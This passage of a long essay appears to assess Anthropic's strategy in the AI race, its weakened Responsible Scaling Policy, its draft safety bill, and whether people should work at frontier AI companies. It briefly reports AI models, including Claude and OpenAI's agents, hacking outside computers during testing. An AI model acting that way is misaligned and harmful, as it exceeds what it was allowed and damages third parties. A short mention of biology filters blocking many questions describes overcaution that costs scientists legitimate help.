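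Amodei would dispute CA23's account of the plan. In his second essay, he proposes a law to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small voluntary version of it. Jasmine Sun of The New York Times, quoted in The Week, gives an account closer to CA23's. She writes that Anthropic will use money from its stock market listing to reach self-improving AI before its rivals.

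Even a lead of several months may be too short. In his first essay, Amodei said that an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. A month is at most a twelfth of that, and even if AI assistants made alignment research five times as fast, it would be worth only five months of today's work. Amodei proposes that the whole industry slow down together, so that no company has to use up its own lead to gain the time. But that plan depends on an agreement, which a company can sign without being far ahead.

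A company can also use the same lead for only one pause. To pause again before the next model, it must first pull ahead again, which it can do only through the capability work that puts pressure on its rivals.

### The cost of one more competitor

Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model gives a rough idea of how much risk a new competitor adds. With μ = 2, e = 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, including its own, two teams take full precautions. A third team lowers everyone's safety level to two thirds and raises the risk of disaster from zero to one third. A fourth would raise the risk to one half, so each new team adds less risk than the one before.

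Anthropic's founders could reply that the first two teams in this example are already perfectly careful, which leaves a newcomer nothing to fix. The founders left OpenAI because they thought the existing companies weren't careful enough. The model also leaves out unusually careful newcomers, and no team in it can teach its rivals anything. It can't show that Anthropic has done more harm than good, but it does show that a careful company still has to make up for the extra pressure it adds.

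How much Anthropic adds to the pressure to race depends on why its rivals are racing. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky rejected the idea that everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If the other companies would go as fast as they can anyway, one more competitor changes little. Mowshowitz, however, thinks that Anthropic's progress induces others to race.

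Amodei's hiring story supports Mowshowitz on this point. If other companies change their policies because a few engineers preferred Anthropic, they probably also respond when customers prefer its models. They may respond more strongly, because losing customers costs them money immediately. It is therefore hard to argue that Anthropic greatly influences its rivals' safety but barely affects their speed.

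Anthropic is also a much larger competitor than it was in 2023, when it defended building AI at the frontier. It said then that it generally didn't publish its capability research, because it didn't want to speed up progress. Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its stock market listing, according to The Week. In a note titled *Anthropic*, the software designer Andy Matuschak had complained that the company's 2023 statement didn't discuss incentives. He expected its founders, funders and employees to face enormous pressure to go faster, and wanted to know how they would resist it.

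### Whether the argument proves too much

OpenAI's founders used much the same reasoning about Google in 2015. Six years later, some of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic. Sun describes Amodei as believing that humanity's survival depends on Anthropic beating "less responsible" competitors, including OpenAI, which was itself supposed to make the race safer.

Anyone who thinks they are more careful than the current leaders can reuse the argument. Soares says heads of AI companies regularly claim to be racing more safely than the competition, and they can't all be right. One of them might be, but a founder's confidence in her own carefulness is weak evidence, because the founders she wants to replace were confident too.

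*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies a general version of this problem. Several people want to do good, and each can take the same action without the others' consent. Each judges separately whether it would help. A harmful action will happen if just one of them mistakenly thinks it would help. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

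In their model, nobody is selfish or biased in favour of acting. The action has a true value V, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is less than x. One person will think the action is good with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N people will think so with probability 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single person goes ahead with the harmful action 16% of the time. The chance that someone does is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

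A person who understands this should act only if the action looks clearly better than doing nothing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the person's estimate should be when the true values also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. It should exceed 0.54 if two people could act and 1 if four could.

One of their historical examples resembles the argument for building AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on one, so he shared the idea and helped start Britain's bomb project. He was right that other scientists would have the same idea. But he later thought he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project.

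The unilateralist's curse doesn't apply directly to Anthropic, because the model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, and Anthropic's founders believed that it mattered a great deal who built AI. But the curse does apply to their belief about how careful they would be. That belief could be wrong, and the people most likely to start an AI company meant to be careful are the ones who think most highly of their own caution.

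Some evidence favors Anthropic's founders. Many people in AI safety shared their fears and supported the company when it began, and some wealthy donors invested in it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of consultation, though it helps less if everyone consulted has read the same books and shares the same mistakes.

The curse can also prevent something good if everyone has to agree to it. Suppose a joint pause has a true value of +1, and four companies judge it with the same random errors as before. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the pause harmful, so about half the time at least one will refuse and the pause will fail.

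## Anthropic's promises of restraint

A joint pause can also fail because each company expects the others to cheat, so a company that wants its rivals to slow down has to convince them that it will too. Anthropic's founders asked people to trust that they would hold back when it mattered, and outsiders have closely recorded what they said.

People use the word "promise" for three different things. A *binding commitment* is one a company can't drop without a penalty, because of a contract, a court or money it would forfeit. A *stated intention* is a plan the company has described but may change. An *uncorrected impression* is something listeners believe, though nobody said it outright, and that the company doesn't correct. A landlord who signs a lease at a fixed rent has made a binding commitment. If she only says she has no plans to raise the rent, she has stated an intention. If her tenant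 assumes from her friendliness that the rent will never rise, and she notices but says nothing, she has left an impression uncorrected.

### What early backers heard

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, spoke to Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would train models at least as good as anyone's and study them privately. It would release only its second-best models, and would wait for a competitor to release something stronger before catching up.

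In public Amodei was vaguer. He said on a podcast that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, build far bigger models than other companies or stir up excitement about them. He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". This was a stated intention, and "close" could mean either slightly ahead of other companies' models or slightly behind them.

In a leaked pitch deck for investors, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics thought this contradicted what Moskovitz had heard. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company could keep its best model private and still deter newcomers, because it could release that model or cut its prices as soon as a competitor appeared. Others doubted that investors would put billions into a company that planned always to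 sell an inferior product.

There is no sign that what Amodei told Moskovitz was a binding commitment. Nobody has produced a written version, and Anthropic would have forfeited nothing by breaking it. When a LessWrong member later asked some employees about it, they said it might have been a priority at the time but was never an explicit policy. If so, Anthropic dropped a stated intention without telling people who were counting on it. But Evan Hubinger, who moved from MIRI to Anthropic, recalled that before he joined, he had understood only that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models, not that it would never advance the state of the art. If that was all Amodei meant, Moskovitz had a mistaken impression that nobody corrected. Anthropic could have resolved either problem with a short public statement.

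### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version, Opus, beat its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Critics said that Anthropic had misled people, either by pushing the frontier after letting them think it wouldn't or by overstating how good Opus was.

Defenders pointed out that, apart from one set of very hard science questions, Opus did little better than the year-old GPT-4 and worse than a newer version of it. They expected OpenAI to release something stronger soon. In their view, Anthropic had matched the leaders and added some marketing hype. That is a reasonable defence of one launch, but Anthropic later released models that plainly did advance the frontier, and it never explained whether its policy had changed.

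Another reader was amazed that anyone had believed in the policy, arguing that a company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment was never going to hold back for long. Someone else replied that Anthropic's first supporters had made up their minds before ChatGPT, when an all-out contest for trillions of dollars was harder to foresee. A third reader guessed that Anthropic had really meant not to push the frontier much, but changed its mind between late 2022 and early 2023.

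The impression that Anthropic would show restraint was useful to the company while it lasted, because engineers who worried about a race could join with less guilt. One participant in the dispute, who had reportedly been sharing technical ideas with Anthropic, said they would probably stop sharing them for a while.

### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic promised to delay training or releasing a model until the safeguards for the model's level of capability were ready. That year it also promised to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The third level, ASL-3, came to cover models that might help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, and required defences against misuse and theft.

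*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) presented responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a better version of what pause campaigners wanted. Hubinger welcomed the campaigning but thought it lacked a coherent policy, and he considered a good RSP a concrete first step. In March 2024 he wrote that Anthropic's strategy was to "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the conditions would ever stop anything, and another reader agreed that Anthropic could work through its security checklist and carry on.

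The second version of Anthropic's RSP also contained an escape clause. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, since it would then be adding little to the risk. The idea of an RSP came from Holden Karnofsky and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and METR had recommended a similar clause in 2023. METR's version allowed a developer to keep scaling if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe.

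On paper, the RSP was a stated intention with a published exception, and Anthropic could rewrite it at any time. Employees described it as more binding than that, according to a critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later essay by Karnofsky. The critic reported that Anthropic staff had said on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound them to a mast, as Odysseus had his sailors bind him so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Odysseus also ordered his sailors to ignore him if he begged to be released, but nobody at Anthropic had similar orders to hold the company to its policy.

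The policy still changed what the company did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That took work from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, even though it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

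### Dropping the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer committed it to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. The new version turned the old list of required safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promised regular Risk Reports on how dangerous its models were, some outside review, and a Roadmap of safety goals that it could revise.

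GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes two of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. The first is that if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less responsible developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

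Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, described how that second problem affected Anthropic's staff. The next safety level would probably have required the company to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought they might need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to get it in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to find that their models lacked the relevant abilities. He didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

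He also doubted that a lone pause would persuade anyone. There is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic had spent more than nine months in that position over biological weapons, despite paying for a large trial. He thought that if it paused in that position, most people would conclude that it was crying wolf. Some companies close behind the leaders, he said, would treat a pause as an opportunity. The models of a race in which neither side will stop alone require one side's restraint to make the other's more likely. If he is right about these companies, Anthropic's restraint would not have that effect on them.

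Karnofsky's critics mostly accepted that a company may change a bad policy, but they complained that people had relied on this one, in some cases to choose their careers. He replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few details of who had promised what to whom. He thought the company was responsible for giving the impression of a binding pledge, and he wished the first RSP hadn't given it. Hubinger said the original policy had been perfectly clear about when Anthropic would pause. A critic answered that it left out the most important condition, which was that Anthropic's leaders would still have to think pausing was a good idea when the time came.

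Another reader pointed out that Karnofsky's family stood to make a fortune from Anthropic's stock market listing. That matters for his claims about pressure inside the company, because readers have to take his word for them, but it doesn't refute his argument about perverse incentives, which anyone can check.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it better to abandon the commitments openly than to break them quietly just before a release. But he objected to Karnofsky's view that the change was an ordinary revision of a living document. The old exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards if someone else was already passing the threshold, while the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to pass it. He concluded that only "statements of intent" were left, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a real sacrifice to pause for a long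 time.

### Two broader indictments

Yudkowsky said he had never believed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader of Mowshowitz's post couldn't find a written prediction from Yudkowsky, though Habryka remembered him making one loudly at a conference in 2024. The reader thought Mikhail Samin had a better claim to say "I told you so", because Samin had published *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* in November 2025.

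Samin's essay also reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive at the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another early investor, shared Moskovitz's understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. Samin also found that Anthropic had removed the promise to prepare financially for a pause from later versions of the RSP without including the removal in the list of changes. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic weakened its requirement to guard against theft by its own employees. Karnofsky says that staff had never agreed on what the requirement meant, and that stopping a sophisticated insider was unrealistic in the time available.

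Some of Samin's evidence comes from people he doesn't name, but some is public. Anthropic had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and in some cases not to reveal that they had signed. In July 2024, after Habryka made these terms public, Anthropic said it was removing them. A co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. The researcher Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said his very explicitly forbade it. Former employees are among the few people who can tell whether a company means what it says, so these agreements made Anthropic's other promises harder to check.

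In 2023 Anthropic also wrote that it should act as if AI safety might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. By July 2025, according to Samin, Amodei was saying he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would have no way to control the technology. He seemed to have reversed the burden of proof that the company had set for itself.

Samin's main argument is that these changes nearly always move Anthropic closer to OpenAI. If its leaders were simply learning from experience, he argues, some of their revisions should have made the company stricter and others looser. This pattern is suggestive, but a single mistake could also produce it. Karnofsky says that he and others overestimated how much governments would want to slow AI down, and anyone who discovered that error would loosen several policies at once. Samin accepts that other frontier companies are worse.

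Relying on reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, a critic on the EA Forum argued that Anthropic's founders had already been "moderate accelerationists" at OpenAI. Hao writes that in 2019 Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe. He asked for all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer to train GPT-3, at a time when other researchers thought a few dozen was a lot.

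This closely resembles the policy Gwern heard about three years later, but OpenAI didn't stick to it. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. DeepMind then put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Facebook pressed their bosses to do the same. Amodei didn't run OpenAI, so he couldn't guarantee that it would hold a model back, whatever he intended. The critic's own evidence also limits the charge, since Google's and Facebook's leaders didn't commit fully until OpenAI released ChatGPT, after Amodei had left. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and acknowledges that the essay isn't balanced.

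### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Nathan Calvin's October 2026 list of nine complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces with Amodei's reply, includes the revised RSP and the company's enormous spending on computing power and AI research. Calvin also says Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains no binding commitments about how it uses models internally. He cites a letter to Congress in which the company blamed incidents of Claude hacking outsiders on badly configured tests rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that letter.

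Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and predated his call to slow the industry down. He defended the new RSP and the compliance framework as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, its draft bill and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei then gave his own list of choices that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill. The company blocks so many questions about biology that scientists joke about it and competitors advertise their looser rules. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even when they operate through other countries. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should be able to block new models, and he says people attacked him fiercely for it. He also says Anthropic's public stance in its dispute with the Department of War in February 2026 could have badly damaged the company.

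The biology filters are good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety, because the cost recurs and outsiders can see it. But Amodei's list is mainly about how Anthropic sells its models and what it says in public, while much of Calvin's is about how fast it builds them, so both lists can be accurate. The item on Amodei's list closest to restraint in a race is the delayed release of Mythos, which he described as Anthropic's choice rather than an RSP requirement. A company can also keep using a model itself while delaying its release.

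Amodei granted that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them were schemes, though he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases. Either way, the list shows what the company has done when its leaders agreed with the sacrifice, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would need to know what Anthropic will do when its leaders disagree with one.

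### What would make restraint credible

Outside verification can show whether a company is doing what it said it would. Karnofsky hopes that Risk Reports and outside review will let people compare companies and shame the careless ones. He also thinks companies will be more honest in a report that doesn't trigger a pause. That makes sense, but it means an evaluator who finds a serious danger can publicise it without being able to stop the company. A company that can choose its own evaluator may also pick the most lenient one.

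A second approach is to make the company pay for breaking its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leading company did about 1.5% better by racing than by slowing down alone, so a penalty of 2% of its expected profits would have changed its decision. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested that Anthropic sell an option to exchange two OpenAI shares and $1,000 for one Anthropic share. OpenAI could buy the option before agreeing to slow down.

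Suppose an OpenAI share is worth $500 and an Anthropic share $1,500. Using the option would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,500, so nobody would do it. If Anthropic then broke the agreement and pulled ahead, its shares might rise to $3,000 while OpenAI's fell to $300. OpenAI could now give up $1,600 to get $3,000, and Anthropic's other shareholders would bear the loss. But Anthropic would also have to pay if its shares rose for an unrelated reason, such as inventing a better spreadsheet, and if cheating led to human extinction, nobody would be left to collect. Anthropic's abandoned promise to keep enough money for a pause was a simpler version of the idea. It would have ensured that Anthropic could afford to stop, without penalizing it for continuing.

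The third approach is law. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that the European Union's code of practice already calls for developers to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require them to follow their own safety frameworks. Such rules bring a stated intention closer to a binding commitment. But a company that writes its own framework can escape a duty by rewriting the framework, and the rules give it a reason to promise less in the first place.

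Anthropic had a chance to propose something stronger in the draft bill it shared with Congress in 2026. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The Department of Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model threatened to cause over $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the near future. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

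Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the threshold came from existing California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He added that a court could halt a company's internal use of a model, not just its release. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz called that a big improvement, but he thought the government must be able to halt a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. He also noted that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face would have fallen below the threshold.

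Charlie Bullock, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was less critical. He called the draft a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and said no other frontier company had proposed as much, although it gave the government less power to write rules and order emergency shutdowns than a bill already before Congress. He could see a respectable reason for limiting those powers, since they are the ones a president could most easily abuse against an AI company he disliked, and Anthropic had spent part of the year publicly fighting the administration that would have held them.

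## Whether to work for or invest in a frontier company

Anthropic can change most of its promises, so an engineer with a job offer from the company can't be sure how it will behave after she joins. She also has to work out how much difference she would make, because someone else will probably take the job if she declines it.

### Replaceability

A worker is *replaceable* to the extent that someone else would have done the same work if she hadn't. The more replaceable she is, the smaller her counterfactual impact.

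Suppose an engineer's work brings advanced AI one day nearer. If 90% of that work would have happened without her, she has sped AI up by 0.1 day; if 50% would have, by 0.5 day. To make up for that, she has to save the whole alignment field 0.1 or 0.5 day of work. If 1,000 people work on alignment, that is 100 or 500 days of one researcher's work, which is a lot for one person.

If an employee of a frontier company is replaceable, her good work is replaceable too. If someone else would have done 90% of it, a full day's worth adds only 0.1 day's worth. When the same share applies to the harm, both shrink by the same proportion, so a job that does more harm than good is not justified by her being replaceable. Replaceability helps her case only if her replacement would have done the harm without the good, for example by writing the same code but never objecting to a rushed release.

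This calculation also goes wrong when many people use it at once. Suppose 100 engineers each do work that speeds up AI by one day, and each expects 90% of that work to happen without them. Each counts a speed-up of 0.1 day, for a total of 10 days. But each is relying partly on the other 99 as replacements. If all 100 turned the job down, the company might replace only half of their work, and AI would arrive 50 days later. Each engineer could therefore speed up alignment work by 0.1 day and conclude that she had done no harm, even though the group had sped up AI by 40 days more than it sped up alignment.

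80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career guide substantially revised in 2024, gives little weight to the argument that someone else would fill the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so that person will probably do more than the runner-up would have, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people. If so, an extra recruit adds to the total work done.

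An anonymous adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes used another method and also estimated that one more researcher would speed up AI only slightly. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add 1/6,000 to the field. If AI were ten years away and progress depended only on the number of researchers, that researcher would bring it forward by about 15 hours. The adviser thought that what the researcher learned could help AI safety by much more than this. But someone who trains the largest models at OpenAI probably speeds up the field more than the average conference author does. 80,000 Hours doesn't completely reject the adviser's argument, but it is wary of it because people can use it to excuse unethical work.

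### How 80,000 Hours' advice changed

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours said that many jobs at leading AI companies had a high potential to reduce risk, and it listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance as an advantage. By August 2024 it said this of "some" jobs, and warned that wanting to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. In the EA Forum version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) gave "it's complicated" as their overall verdict and explained that events over the previous year had made them more concerned about these companies.

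80,000 Hours' advice on working for a frontier company depends mainly on the job. It recommends considering alignment research, some governance work, writing a company's safety policies, and protecting its models from theft. As a rule of thumb, it advises against any job whose main effect is to speed up AI. It thinks training ever larger models does this most, while adapting a finished model or building a product with it does less, although a successful product helps pay for the next model. It also counts marketing, fundraising and human resources as speeding up AI, because they help the whole company grow. It suggests avoiding such jobs unless you trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them.

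80,000 Hours accepts two exceptions to the rule: slowing down now could create an overhang, and a responsible company might keep more careless ones out of the field by moving faster. Anyone who relies on the second has to believe that such a company exists.

In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless for effective altruists to advertise its vacancies. Raemon also opposed listing Anthropic's jobs but thought that case was less clear. The person who ran the job board replied that a listing wasn't an endorsement, and that the board now listed only OpenAI's security and direct safety jobs. Even a reckless company wants its security staff to stop competitors from stealing its models, and the world is safer if they succeed.

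This is a good defence of the security jobs, because a security engineer can succeed whatever her employer's motives are. A safety researcher depends much more on her employer, which has to give her computing power and act on what she finds.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI had advanced faster than expected that year. In *What should you do next?*, it also tells people who already work at frontier companies that they have rare expertise and influence, which "may disappear soon".

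### Joe Carlsmith and Jacob Coxon

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in autumn 2025, after nearly seven years, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He published his reasons before he started. He thought advanced AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic could play an important part in human extinction. He believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any of them try.

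Even so, he thought the job might be the best way for him to help. Like Anthropic's founders, he thought a frontier company was unusually well placed to do safety research and set an example, and he considered Anthropic unusually likely to do both. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He also wanted to see from the inside how companies made the decisions he had written about.

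Carlsmith noted that his own job, writing better instructions for AI systems, won't help much if most of the danger comes from systems that disobey their instructions. He gave this possibility some weight but still thought the work was worth trying. He said he would admit his mistake and leave if he came to regret joining.

Coxon gave his reasons for leaving on 7 September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he wrote that neither of his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, was acting responsibly. He said people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He urged other researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, and asked whether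 they should keep working because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions.

Carlsmith and Coxon largely agree about the danger, but they had different jobs. Coxon worked on pretraining, which is near the top of 80,000 Hours' list of work to avoid, while Carlsmith's job is mainly to influence how a model behaves. Someone who follows 80,000 Hours' rule could approve of both decisions. But Coxon appealed to researchers at frontier companies in general, including those who work on safety.

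Two of those safety researchers agreed with much of what he said and didn't resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

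### Complicity

An engineer who helps build something that could kill everyone can't excuse herself by pointing out that 90% of her work would have happened without her, just as a getaway driver can't excuse himself because the gang had another driver ready. 80,000 Hours agrees that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would otherwise do it.

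Carlsmith replies that a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he doesn't think the decision to work there depends on that. He knows people worried about AI who work at places he considers more likely to be harmful, and he believes they are right to work there, both morally and in terms of the consequences. He admits that this is partly an intuition.

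The intuition is reasonable for someone like a doctor in a brutal prison, who treats the prisoners and doesn't help anyone mistreat them. It is weaker for a safety researcher whose work also makes the product easier to sell, as RLHF may have done, and it doesn't excuse a pretraining engineer. The doctor's patients also benefit from her presence, whereas most of the people AI endangers never agreed to the risk. Carlsmith himself thinks no private company should be able to impose that risk on them. Supporters of the view Scott Alexander calls SURA go further and say all employees should quit.

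### Pay and colleagues

People who join a frontier company with good intentions may find it hard to keep judging it fairly. 80,000 Hours reports that some people it consulted advised against these jobs for this reason. Companies tend to hire people who believe in the company's work, so a new employee mostly hears from colleagues who think the work is good for the world. Many companies also reward staff for staying several years, and some people stay longer than they think they should because they don't want to lose the money.

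When Carlsmith announced his move, a LessWrong reader asked why someone whose job was to evaluate Claude's character would accept shares in Anthropic. If he ever concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, saying so could cost him a fortune. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to take the shares for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and his family. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

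An Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that he had argued internally for things that would cost the company money and couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed but thought his friends and his secure, prestigious job probably biased him far more than the shares did.

Employees who promise to donate their shares still have a reason to want Anthropic to make money, even if they don't want any of it for themselves. According to another employee, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their shares. If one of them held $10 million in shares and pledged half, charities would get $20 million, but they would get only $10 million if the share price halved before she donated.

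A better precaution is to decide in advance what would make you leave. One person who joined Anthropic in 2021 listed such conditions and resolved not to count pay or promised donations as a reason to stay. One condition was a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, a critic asked what would count as a violation if that didn't. Such a list is less useful if its conditions depend on rules the company can rewrite.

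Some people do give up the money. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. But nobody knows how many others had the same doubts and stayed for the shares.

### How much employees can change

Employees have helped reverse a frontier company's decision at least once, though this didn't help people worried about safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, staff helped bring him back by threatening to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI couldn't replace so many employees at once, even though any one of them was replaceable.

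OpenAI's safety researchers had much less power the following spring. The company had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, but the team reportedly didn't get it. Several senior members resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Other efforts have done somewhat better:

- Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. It stopped after a public outcry.
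- More recently, OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities. 80,000 Hours says this led to "meaningful clarifications and commitments", but it doesn't say what they were.
- In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan gives the number as more than 1,300. The signatories included founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist.

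Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated why their models had attacked outside computers. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best one it had released. Senior executives also backed the letter, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary employees can achieve alone.

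Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, helped put defences against bioterrorism into the company's products, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. When he resigned, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". So an insider can get safeguards built and still find that the company often won't put safety first.

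A safety researcher may not need to influence her bosses, because she can do useful research and publish it. A sceptic on the EA Forum doubted that one more researcher would make much difference, and warned that she might not be free to take important discoveries to another employer. She also may not keep the job she accepted, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try other roles instead.

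### Whether careful people should stay

Some people argue against resigning because it leaves the company to those who care less. But this argument works only if the careful employees have some influence, since otherwise the company will be no more dangerous without them.

OpenAI's history is some evidence for staying at a frontier company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and more safety researchers left in 2024. Each departure made it easier for the remaining leaders to do what they wanted. But the researchers who left in 2024 said they hadn't been getting enough support, so it isn't clear what they could have achieved by staying.

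People who leave can also be useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of two people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Governments can't pay as much as AI companies, so a careful person may be harder to replace in government than at Anthropic. Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that Carlsmith worried about adding to them.

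A resignation can also draw attention to the danger. Fortune counts Coxon's as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at frontier companies since 2023, and the earlier ones had much less effect on the public. Someone who resigns to raise the alarm can therefore expect less attention than Coxon got. An employee who stays has reason to decide what would make her leave, because she could always justify staying on the grounds that someone less careful could take her place.

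### Jaan Tallinn and Wei Dai

Investors are easier to replace than engineers, since one person's dollar buys the same chips as another's. In 2023 Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). He had put more than $100 million into start-ups hoping to steer AI toward safety, but by then he thought the plan had failed.

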